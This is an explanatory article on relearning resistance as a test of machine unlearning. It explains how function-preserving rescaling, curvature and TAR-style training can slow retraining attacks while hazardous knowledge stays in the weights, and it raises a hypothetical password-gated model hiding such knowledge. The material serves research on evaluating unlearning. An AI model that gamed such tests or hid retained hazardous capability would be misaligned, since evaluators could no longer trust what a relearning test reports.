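# Relearning resistance as a safety metric, and what happens when it becomes a target

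## What does relearning speed measure, and why is it read as a sign of removal?

Relearning resistance measures how hard it is to teach an AI model something its developers have tried to remove. A tester trains the model again and records how much training it takes to bring the knowledge or behaviour back. Researchers generally conclude that the model had kept it if it returns within a few steps, and many conclude that it was gone if it returns slowly. The measure comes from machine unlearning, the part of machine learning that deals with removing things from trained models. In AI safety it matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone who can download a model can also retrain it.

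### Learning, fine-tuning and unlearning

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the outputs are wrong, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each weight raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain gradient descent moves each weight slightly against its gradient. Adam, a common choice for language models, also keeps a running record of past gradients and uses it to scale each weight's move. The learning rate, or step size, sets how large the moves are. If it is very small, the model hardly changes. If it is very large, the loss jumps around and may never settle. One update is called a step, and one pass through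 the data is called an epoch.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model after its original training, usually on far less data. It tends to work quickly because the weights already hold much of what the new task requires.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model while keeping the rest. The forget set is the data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set is the data on which performance should not change. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activations only when the input concerns the unwanted topic. All three methods approximate the exact solution, which is to train a new model without the forget set. *Stress Testing Unlearning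 Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Unlearning can remove knowledge, so that the weights no longer hold it in any recoverable form, or merely suppress it, so that the model stops showing it but the weights still hold it. Obstruction is a property of the weights that makes retraining slow or unstable, whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. A model can therefore suppress a fact and obstruct its recovery at the same time, and from the outside this combination looks much like removal.

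*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal formally. The definition applies to a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the answer if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero. This means that if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can check this directly on a large model, since it would mean training many copies in worlds with different facts, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

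### Why output tests fell short

The obvious way to test unlearning is to ask the model questions about the forget set. If it used to answer correctly and now scores no better than chance, that can mean either that the information is gone or that the model still holds the answers and has learned not to give them.

Several results show that this happens in practice. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The unlearning method RMU had lowered a model's score from 64.4% to 29.9%. After fine-tuning on a handful of samples from the retain set, the model scored 62.4%. So little harmless data could hardly have taught it that much biology.

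Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause inside the network by estimating how strongly each neuron pushed the model towards or away from the unwanted answer, before and after unlearning. Removal should weaken the pushes towards the answer, but they mostly found stronger pushes away from it, while the neurons that carried the knowledge were largely unchanged. On one small Llama model, every method they tried brought forget-set accuracy to 0%. Retraining on part of the forget set then raised accuracy on the remaining part to as much as 75.5%, compared with 91.9% before unlearning.

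In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that unlearning installs a shared inhibitor, a single mechanism that blocks a whole family of answers, and that retraining on any few of those answers disables the inhibitor for all of them.

Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to suppress behaviour first and remove knowledge much later, if at all. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar with fully known rules, then fine-tuned them on text that left out half the rules. The omitted rules soon almost disappeared from the models' writing. But the models' internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps, and the models could still use the rules to interpret text that contained them. During that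 interval, a test of outputs alone would have wrongly suggested that the rules had been removed.

### From outputs to hitting times

Relearning tests use an idea from transfer learning. Tran and Woo (2026) argue in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* that a model pretrained on relevant data learns a related task faster than a randomly initialized one, even when both start out equally bad at it. Learning speed can therefore reveal relevant knowledge that the model's initial score on the task doesn't show.

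The usual way to express that speed is a hitting time. Call the released weights θ₀. At each step t the tester draws a batch of attack data, computes the gradient gₜ, and lets the optimizer O produce new weights with step size ηₜ:

θₜ₊₁ = O(θₜ, gₜ, ηₜ)

Let A(θₜ) be the model's accuracy on the forgotten task after t steps, c the threshold that counts as recovery, and B the largest number of steps the tester is willing to run. The hitting time is then

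τ = min { t ≤ B : A(θₜ) ≥ c }

If the tester measures loss instead of accuracy, the inequality reverses. If the model doesn't reach the threshold within the budget B, the tester knows only that τ > B.

The relearning time τ depends on the released weights, the attack data, the optimizer, the step sizes, the random seed that fixes the order of the batches, the threshold and the budget. It is therefore a property of the model and the retraining procedure together, although people speak of it as a property of the model alone, and a single run gives only one draw from a distribution.

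Some of these choices can make the measure useless. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) first set the threshold at the original model's loss on the forget set. Most methods returned to that loss within one epoch, so the test could not distinguish between them. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines relearn time as the number of epochs needed to regain the original accuracy. It gives the standard reading that a short time means the model probably kept more information, but warns that the epoch count alone can mislead.

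The data used for relearning matter at least as much. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a language model unlearn the names of fictitious authors. After a certain amount of gradient ascent, retraining on other facts about the same authors recovered none of the names, even after many steps. Retraining on questions with the same wording about different authors recovered them after a few steps. The researchers also re-examined a published ranking of relearning data by topic. The original comparison had given larger datasets more steps and had measured recovery only at the end of an epoch, although recovery rises and falls during training. When they gave each dataset the same number of steps and used its best result, most of the ranking disappeared.

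Tran and Woo's relearning convergence delay adds up, over the whole course of retraining, the gap between the model's error on the forget set and the lowest error it will reach. It requires no threshold and uses the entire error curve, whereas a hitting time uses only one point. Tran and Woo state that the result still depends on the learning algorithm.

### Two tests, two rankings

τ depends on much besides the weights, so two reasonable tests can rank the same two models differently for resistance. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, using networks small enough that a reader can see the knowledge in the weights. The experimenters trained each network to recognize several logical clauses, then made it unlearn one. They allowed 60 epochs of retraining and counted the lost clause as recovered once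 the network correctly identified 80% of the cases that satisfy it.

| Unlearning method | Median epochs to recovery, retraining on the lost clause | Median epochs to recovery, retraining on other clauses only | Distance of the clause's encoding from the original (0 = identical, 1 = unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (all runs recovered) | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) | 0.000 |
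| Task vector | 10 (all runs recovered) | 14 (17% of runs never recovered) | 0.004 |
| Distillation | 17 (all runs recovered) | none recovered | 1.013 |

A task vector is the change in weights that extra training on a concept would cause, and subtracting it is meant to undo the learning. The task-vector networks are more resistant to relearning on the first test, but only slightly, since the reported spreads overlap (6 to 9 epochs against 5 to 13). The gradient-ascent networks are much more resistant on the second test. That gap is larger than the medians suggest, because the gradient-ascent median of 37 can describe only the minority of runs that recovered at all.

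The two tests leave open whether the knowledge was removed, but the last column, which gives the figures for the neurons that detect the clause, shows that gradient ascent and the task vector left its encoding almost unchanged. More than half of the gradient-ascent runs failed to recover within the budget even though the knowledge was still there. Only distillation, which trains a fresh network to imitate the old one on everything except the clause, produced an encoding unrelated to the original. Even so, when the retraining data contained only the clause, the distilled networks took just two and a half times as long to relearn it as the gradient-ascent ones.

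The same kind of reversal occurs in language models, where which method looks safer depends on the attack the tester assumes. In Yang and colleagues' Llama experiments, retraining on a small part of the forget set brought back 68.4% accuracy on the rest after gradient ascent and 48.1% after gradient difference. Retraining on unrelated instruction-following data brought back 16.7% after gradient ascent and 33.3% after gradient difference.

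### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger saw two problems with relearning time. First, it has no reliable baseline, so when a fact returns after a given number of steps, the tester cannot tell whether the model recalled it or learned it afresh. Second, methods that slow fine-tuning distort the measurement. Deeb and Roger therefore tested whether retraining brought back facts that were not in the retraining data, instead of measuring how fast facts came back.

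The test uses a set of independent facts, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. The developer applies unlearning to all of them. The experimenters then split the facts at random into a part T, which the attacker may use, and a part V, which stays hidden. They retrain the model on T and test it on V. Since T contains no information about V, correct answers on V must come from knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning.

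They ran this mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Three of the datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from the MMLU benchmark, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They put four fifths of the facts in T and one fifth, 157 questions, in V. They counted only unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. To get a recovery rate, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For pretrained knowledge, this rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the dates of events, retraining restored accuracy on V even when the unlearning had been severe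 enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

The results differed on a fourth dataset, which paired invented names with random birth years. The model had to learn these facts by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to no recovery, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining. The facts had seemed recoverable in an early version of the dataset, which mistakenly contained duplicate names with different birthdays. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the work, Roger concluded from the corrected result that unlearning tests on freshly taught synthetic facts may overstate how well a method works. It is still unclear why such facts are easier to unlearn. Roger and Deeb suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only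 superficially. A commenter on the post suggested that random facts are stored in isolation in the weights because they have no connection to anything else.

Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts had been suppressed. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers and then unlearned them using only the second half, so the layers holding the facts never changed. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%, so the test detected the deliberate hiding. However, they do not take a negative result as proof of removal. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts would not restore the model's access to the others, and accuracy on V would stay low even though the network still held all the facts.

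In layered unlearning, Qian and colleagues unlearn the data in stages so that several distinct inhibitors form instead of one shared mechanism. In a toy classifier, retraining on one group of points restored accuracy on a second group to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. They attribute the gain to the extra inhibitors, which means it comes from better suppression rather than removal.

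### Recovery from retained data alone

Perfect unlearning is hard to define in language models because knowledge overlaps and has no clear boundaries. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied small image classifiers, where it was practical to train the ideal comparison model from scratch without the forget set.

Their main experiment used ResNet-18, a standard network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The forget set was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. They had to be atypical because a model will classify a typical picture of an aeroplane correctly even if it has never trained on it, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model remembers that picture. The model can reliably classify an atypical picture correctly only if it has trained on it.

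After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was near 50%, about the same as for the model trained from scratch, so the unlearned model would have passed an output test. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% with several of the unlearning methods, but stayed just under 50% for the model trained from scratch. The gap was again large when they drew the forget set from all ten classes. The forgotten pictures had left traces that training on the retained pictures was enough to revive. How far unlearning had moved the weights from the original model predicted fairly well which methods were vulnerable to this recovery.

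This is very clear evidence of suppression, because the attack data did not contain the answers and a model without the knowledge gained nothing from the same retraining.

### What fast and slow relearning each support

Fast relearning is good evidence that the model kept something, provided the retraining could not have taught it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a memorized secret returned after one step of training on the secret, and concludes that it "was not removed". A probe of the model's internals could read the secret throughout. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) goes further and treats any recovery as a sign of suppression, reasoning that the retraining text contains no direct answers to the test questions.

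A model's score can rise during relearning even if the model retained none of the tested knowledge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions about some invented authors and found that it improved on questions about others it had never encountered, apparently by picking up patterns in how the questions were written. General skills also make some material easy to learn. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) therefore reports a model's recovery both as an absolute score and as the excess over a matched model trained without the data, and treats a positive excess as the stronger evidence of retained knowledge.

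A commenter on Roger's post raised a deeper objection. Suppose everything about Harry Potter could be cut perfectly out of a model. The cut might leave a hole of exactly the right shape for a little retraining to restore what was lost, and the test would then indicate suppression even though the knowledge had been removed. Roger replied that if a small amount of fine-tuning can turn the hole back into the facts, he would not be very confident that an attacker couldn't do the same. This seems right for safety purposes, because a hole with enough structure to regenerate the facts still holds them in a recoverable form.

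Slow relearning supports a much weaker conclusion because it has several possible causes. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be present and the attack may have used the wrong data, the wrong question format or a poor step size. There may also be several inhibitors blocking the knowledge when the tester expected one, or the weights may obstruct training in general. Researchers have interpreted similar curves in opposite ways. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a loss that stays high deep into retraining means much of the knowledge was "removed deeply enough that recovery remains slow". It has some support for this, since its model needed as many steps as one trained on strictly filtered data. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes its own slower recovery as "delayed rather than prevented", because accuracy kept climbing as retraining went on. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned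 models relearned handwritten digits less readily than a model retrained without them. Perfect removal would make the two equal, so some of that resistance must come from something other than removal.

The difference between the two inferences can be put in terms of odds. Let R stand for removal and K for the case in which the weights still hold the knowledge. By Bayes' rule, after a slow result,

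P(R | slow) / P(K | slow) = [P(slow | R) / P(slow | K)] × [P(R) / P(K)]

Slow relearning is evidence of removal only to the extent that models that kept the knowledge rarely relearn slowly. That may be a fair assumption as long as nobody trains for slowness. Training a model to relearn slowly raises P(slow | K), and as the first ratio on the right falls towards one, a slow result changes the tester's opinion less and less. Fast relearning is still evidence that the model kept the knowledge, because training for slowness doesn't give a model without the knowledge a new way to recover it quickly.

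Roger described a severe hypothetical case of this problem, in which a developer finds a way to make models resistant to fine-tuning and uses it on a model that reveals hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password. The information would still be in the weights, but someone who retrained the model on T would conclude that it was not.

Tran and Woo already train models with the goal of maximizing relearning delay, and they take a long delay to indicate "effective removal" of the forget set's influence. For plain gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that the delay cannot exceed the product of two quantities. The first is how far the model's loss on the forget set lies above its minimum, which has at least some connection with what the model can do on the forgotten data. The second is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss,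 which measures how hard the loss is for gradient descent to minimize. This number can be large whether or not the weights still hold the forgotten data.

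## How can relearning slow down when nothing has been removed?

Relearning slows down whenever each retraining step achieves less, and this can happen without the model losing any knowledge. Rescaling a few weights can be enough, even if every output stays the same. A developer might never come across such a change by chance. Training for slow relearning makes it much more likely because the change then counts as progress, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

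### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models this with a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so permits whatever scores above some threshold on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. In a relearning test, G is removal, M is the hitting time, and the threshold is the number of steps a model must withstand.

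Manheim and Garrabrant expand on Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describing four ways the relationship between a metric and its goal can break. All four can affect relearning tests, but some do more damage than others.

The mildest form of Goodhart's law is the regressional one, in which selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for its errors. If a developer unlearns twenty copies of a model with different random seeds and releases the one that relearns most slowly, part of that copy's apparent resistance will be luck, though it may still be more resistant than average.

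The extremal variant of Goodhart's law applies when a metric is pushed outside the range in which people studied it. Testers based their interpretation of slow relearning on models that nobody had trained to relearn slowly. A model that takes a thousand times longer to relearn than any of those may be slow for a different reason.

The causal variant describes obstruction most closely. In this variant, the goal affects the metric only through an intermediate variable, so changing that variable directly can move the metric without affecting the goal. Removal normally lengthens the hitting time by changing the loss that retraining has to reduce. Training that reshapes this loss directly will also lengthen the hitting time, regardless of what the weights still hold.

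The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own interests, such as a developer who must pass a relearning test before releasing a model. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their model, the second party finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or that had never varied before. The curvature of the loss fits this description well. An honest developer would produce the same effect by trying several methods and keeping the one that passes.

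### A model with one trainable weight

A very small model shows how curvature can delay relearning. The input x is either +1 or −1, and the correct label is x itself. The model predicts

s · a · x

The factor s stands for the earlier layers, which pass the input forward as a signal s·x. The weight a connects that signal to the output. The attacker trains only a, and the loss is

L(a) = ½(sa − 1)²

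The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs 0 for both inputs. This is suppression, because the signal s·x still has the sign of the correct answer for any positive s, and only its connection to the output is missing.

Gradient descent with step size η changes a by ηs(1 − sa) at each step. The remaining error, 1 − sa, starts at 1 and shrinks by the same factor every time, so after t steps it is

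(1 − ηs²)ᵗ

If recovery means a loss of 0.005, the error has to fall to 0.1. The number of steps this takes is roughly 2.3/(ηs²).

| Fixed factor s | Step size η | Released output | Steps to reach a loss of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 for both inputs | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 for both inputs | 2,302 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 for both inputs | 22 |

Making s ten times smaller makes relearning about a hundred times slower, because the gradient is ten times smaller, so a moves less, and a given change in a also changes the output ten times less. These two effects multiply to give s², the curvature of the loss. Both models hold the same signal, and the difference between them can't be detected from their released outputs.

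In this model, removal means s = 0, and no value of a can then bring the answer back. At any s above zero the signal survives, but for every budget B the developer can choose s small enough that the hitting time τ exceeds B. At s = 0.01 and the original step size, for example, recovery takes 230,258 steps. A test with a fixed step size and budget therefore cannot distinguish such a model from one that has lost the signal.

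El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed, particularly on how likely very large gaps are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Shrinking s is an example of the weak form, because the delay grows without limit while the knowledge stays where it was. It would become harmful if a developer gave up some real removal to gain the extra delay.

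A tester can get around this obstruction by trying other step sizes, as the last row of the table shows. Changing the optimizer also helps. Suppose the optimizer ignores the size of the gradient and moves a by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the loss, which is essentially what Adam does on its first step. Recovery then takes 9 steps at s = 1 and 90 steps at s = 0.1, so the delay is tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

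### The same effect in a language model

Large models allow similar changes of scale. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, study function-preserving rescaling, which enlarges some weights and shrinks others so that every output stays the same. They prove that, under plain gradient descent, rescaling has the same effect as giving different weights different step sizes. If the matrix A describes the rescaling, training the rescaled model is equivalent to training the original one with the update

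θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηP∇L(θₜ), where P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ

Here ∇L is the gradient. Making a group of weights α times larger divides its effective step size by α². In the one-weight model, moving a factor of ten from s to a divides the effective step size by 100, which matches the table.

The experiment used a language model with 6.9 billion weights, trained on data that had not been filtered for hazardous biology. Before rescaling, the model needed a median of 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions used for retraining. After its attention layers were rescaled, it needed 225. With the same retraining budget, rescaling lowered its final accuracy on held-out questions from 60.0% to 42.7%. There were only three attack seeds, and the held-out scores varied between them by several points, but the drop was much larger. The rescaling took a single pass over the attention weights and required no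 further training or data.

Rosati and colleagues also use a model with a single weight to show that recovery time can change while information stays the same. The weight learns a secret label, +1 or −1, and then trains on harmless examples that pull it towards zero. Its sign still gives the label exactly after any number of harmless updates, so the mutual information between weight and label doesn't change. But the hitting time, which is the time needed to restore the correct output, increases because the model starts further from the answer. In this case, the order of the training data alone can change the hitting time.

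### Two directions with different curvatures

A search over step sizes stops working so well once the loss curves differently in different directions. Suppose the model carries two independent signals, with fixed factors 10 and 1, and the correct label is the sum of the two inputs. The attacker trains a₁ and a₂. Averaged over the four possible inputs, the loss is

L = ½(10a₁ − 1)² + ½(a₂ − 1)²

The curvature is 100 along a₁ and 1 along a₂, so the condition number is 100. The released model has both weights at zero and outputs zero everywhere, just as it would if both factors were 1.

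The steep direction limits the step size. With a step size above 0.02, each update overshoots along a₁ by more than the previous error, so the loss grows. At a step size of 0.01, the error along a₁ vanishes after one step, but the error along a₂ shrinks by only 1% per step, so cutting it tenfold takes 230 steps. Even the best constant step size, about 0.0198, takes 116 steps to cut both errors tenfold.

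An optimizer that corrects for curvature avoids the problem. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, and here it reaches the exact solution in one step. If both factors had been 1, plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 would also have taken one step. The condition number is therefore a property of the weights, and an attacker can work around it with a better optimizer, at least when the curvatures are easy to calculate. In a model with billions of weights, they are hard to calculate, so optimizers have to approximate them. Some defences deliberately exploit this difficulty. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe SpecDef, which they designed to raise curvature while preserving a model's outputs.

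### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo give the condition number a central place in their measure of unlearning. Let Φ(θₜ) be the model's error on the forget set after t steps of relearning, and let θ* be the weights at which relearning ends. Relearning convergence delay is then the integral of the excess error:

RCD = ∫₀^∞ [Φ(θₜ) − Φ(θ*)] dt

In practice, the score is the excess error added up over a finite number of steps. A model scores highly if its error starts high, falls slowly, or both.

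For gradient descent, with Φ as the loss L, their bound is

0 ≤ RCD ≤ κ · [L(θ₀) − L(θ*)]

where κ is the condition number at the released weights and the term in brackets is the excess loss at the start. The argument is short. On a convex loss, with the step size set to one over the largest curvature, every step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the excess loss. After t steps, at most e^(−t/κ) of it is left. The area under that curve is κ, which gives the bound. The proof also assumes that training always reaches the best possible weights, and that the condition number never rises during training. The smallest curvature must be above zero for the bound to be finite. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so for real models the result serves as a guide to what might matter.

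The two-signal model satisfies these assumptions, so we can compare the bound with the actual delay. When both factors are 1, the condition number, excess loss and summed delay are all 1. When the factors are 10 and 1, the excess loss is still 1, but the bound rises to 100 and the summed delay to about 25.6. All of this increase comes from the condition number, while both signals are still present and the released outputs are the same.

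Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, train for this kind of increase. They want to release a model that is hard to adapt to a harmful task but easy to adapt to others. They assume that the attacker keeps the model's internal features fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of them. In their theoretical case, the features are an invertible linear transformation of the input. The classifier can undo this transformation, so the best performance it can reach is unchanged on every task, including the harmful one. The transformation removes no information, but it makes training on the harmful task take longer to reach that performance.

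The researchers tested the idea on house-price data, with predicting sale prices as the harmful task and predicting lot sizes as the harmless one. Training made the condition number about 19 times larger on the harmful task and about 19 times smaller on the harmless one. For each attack step, the researchers had to find the step size that lowered the loss most, because a carelessly chosen size would have hidden the difference between the models. If the two datasets vary most and least along the same directions, no transformation can slow one task and speed up the other.

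Excess loss can also grow without any knowledge being removed. In the one-weight model, setting a to −1/s raises the loss from ½ to 2 because the model now predicts the opposite of the correct answer for both inputs. It still holds the correct answer, since reversing its predictions recovers it. Gradient ascent on the forget set can push a model in this direction, so both parts of the bound can increase while the knowledge stays in the weights.

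Another problem with using the bound as a target is that it gives a maximum relearning time, while a defender needs a minimum. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection to earlier work, including that of Zheng and colleagues, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. A high condition number allows slow relearning but does not guarantee it. In the two-signal model, suppose the developer had released a₂ at its correct value of 1 and set only a₁ to zero. The condition number would still be 100, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 would recover everything in one step because the only error would be in the steep direction.

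Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive lower bounds on the loss that remains during retraining. These bounds depend on both the condition number and the sizes of the gradients, and relearning is slow when the condition number is high and the gradients are small. Their claim that slow convergence requires a high condition number assumes a sensible step size. The one-weight model has a condition number of 1 but still takes 2,302 steps when the step size is too small.

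### What Tran and Woo's method changes

Tran and Woo designed their unlearning method with both parts of the bound in mind. Each update combines ordinary training on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set, which raises the excess loss. It also mixes a little random noise into the weights:

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)ξₜ − η∇L_retain + cη∇L_forget

Here ξₜ is a fresh draw from the distribution used to initialize a new network, α is slightly below 1, and c sets the strength of the gradient ascent. Tran and Woo add the noise because untrained networks tend to have higher condition numbers than trained ones, so moving the weights back towards an untrained state should raise the condition number on the forget set.

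This step could remove information as well as obstruct relearning. Repeatedly multiplying the weights by α shrinks whatever they held, a process known as weight decay. With α at 0.9999, the value Tran and Woo used on two of their datasets, the contribution of the original weights would halve about every 6,900 steps if nothing else acted on them. Once that contribution became small compared with the noise, the information would be lost for good. Each step uses new noise, most of which averages out, so if the process ran alone, the weights would settle at about 0.7% of the spread of a newly initialized network, far short of a full re-initialization. The process works mainly by shrinking the weights, and ordinary training on the retain set rebuilds some of them at the same time.

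Tran and Woo also compare their models with reference models retrained without the forget set, which is the right comparison. In one experiment, an image classifier had to forget a random 30% of its training pictures. With the version of their method that uses noise without gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 50.8%, close to the reference model's 47.0%. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set left it at 60.9%. Matching the reference model's outputs this closely doesn't prove removal, but we wouldn't particularly expect it from a method that only obstructed relearning.

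In Tran and Woo's comparison of delays, the reference model had the longest, at 44.91. Fine-tuning scored 4.32, and SCRUB, which pushes a model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, scored 8.37. So the measure can rank a model that never saw the data above models that probably kept much of it. But random labelling, which trains the model on wrong answers for the forget set, reached 30.82, more than two thirds of the reference model's delay, although Tran and Woo say it only partly reduces the influence of the forgotten data.

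The step sizes add some uncertainty. The theorem adjusts the step size to the largest curvature, so a uniform change of scale, as in the one-weight model, does not change the bound. The image experiments used three fixed step sizes, so a change of scale could affect their results. Tran and Woo found that the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same across these step sizes, but when the model had to forget whole classes, the smallest one made the scores almost indistinguishable.

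Removal cannot account for a delay longer than the reference model's, so that delay is a natural stopping point. Tran and Woo propose maximizing the delay, which sets no such limit.

### Why training takes the cheaper route

Suppose a developer trains a model to maximize

J(θ) = D(θ) − μC(θ)

where D is the relearning delay, C is the damage to performance on the retain set, and μ sets how much that damage counts. Take two changes to the weights that increase D by the same amount, one by removing knowledge and the other by obstructing retraining. The only thing that can separate them in J is the damage each one does. If obstruction does less damage, it scores higher, and nothing in the formula corrects for the knowledge that remains.

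Obstructing relearning is often easier than removing knowledge. A function-preserving rescaling leaves the released outputs unchanged, so C doesn't rise. Removing knowledge from a language model usually harms its other abilities, because the same weights serve many purposes. Deeb and Roger's unlearning of historical dates, for example, could be severe enough to ruin other knowledge and still leave the dates recoverable. Removal can be the easier option for facts that a model holds only loosely, such as the invented birth years in the same study, which two of the three methods seem to have largely removed. A developer who looks only at the final delay can't tell which of these cases applies.

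Nguyen and colleagues use an objective that adds three terms to ordinary safety training. The first penalizes how much one small attack step would lower the loss on harmful data. For small steps, this amount is proportional to the size of the gradient. The other two terms act on estimates of the highest and lowest curvature. None of the three measures what the weights hold. In the one-weight model, making s ten times smaller would cut the first penalty about tenfold and leave the signal in place.

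On WMDP-Bio, Nguyen and colleagues added these terms to NPO, an existing unlearning method that trains a model away from its preferred answers on the forget set. With or without the terms, the unlearned model started at 26% accuracy, about the level of guessing. Relearning raised accuracy to 51% with plain NPO and left it at 26% with the added terms. When the attacker had more examples, the scores rose to 63% and 36%. The paper says that the framework "effectively prevents the knowledge recovery" seen with standard unlearning, but the rise to 36% shows some recovery. The comparison is good evidence of slower relearning under these attacks, but it gives no reason to think that the more resistant model holds less knowledge of biology, since the added terms target only gradients and curvature.

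In their experiments on harmful fine-tuning, a safety classifier flagged 1.0% of a Llama model's responses as harmful after a short attack on its 7 billion weights. After an attack twenty times as long, it flagged 52.5%, only slightly fewer than for two earlier defences. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". Their objective required only a slowdown, and the same concern applies to TAR, an earlier defence that trains language models against simulated retraining attacks.

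## What did a model learn when it was trained to relearn slowly?

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is the best-documented case of training a language model to relearn slowly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* as a way to publish a model's weights without giving away its hazardous knowledge. They released the code and a trained model, and a second group then repeated their attacks. The results suggested that the model had mainly learned to disrupt the start of retraining, and that an attacker could still recover much of its biology knowledge.

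Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model stays safe after a broad range of strong attacks that use limited computing power. This definition concerns how the model behaves after retraining, so it doesn't require removing the harmful knowledge. They note that overwriting the weights with noise would satisfy it, so they also require the model to keep its general abilities.

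### How TAR works

TAR starts by installing an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist retraining. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used Random Mapping, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards random vectors while ordinary training on the retain set preserves its other abilities. In their first experiments, Random Mapping alone lowered the WMDP-Bio score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to 27.3%, close to chance. Relearning attacks raised it back to 59.4% on average, so the safeguard had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

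TAR then trains the safeguarded model against simulated attacks. Each round works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and run a relearning attack on the copy for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along the attack, measure how well the safeguard is holding, using forget-set text that the attack did not train on.
3. Compute the gradient of this measurement at the attacked weights and use it to update the original weights.
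4. In the same update, train the original weights to preserve performance on the retain set.

The biology model went through 750 rounds, or about 48,000 simulated attack steps. The objective is to find weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here E is the average over simulated attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard still holds after an attack. The two λs set how much each term counts, and Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for retention. The retain term is

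L_retain(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

where x is retain-set text, L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, and the last part penalizes the model if its internal activations h_θ drift away from those of the starting model, h₀.

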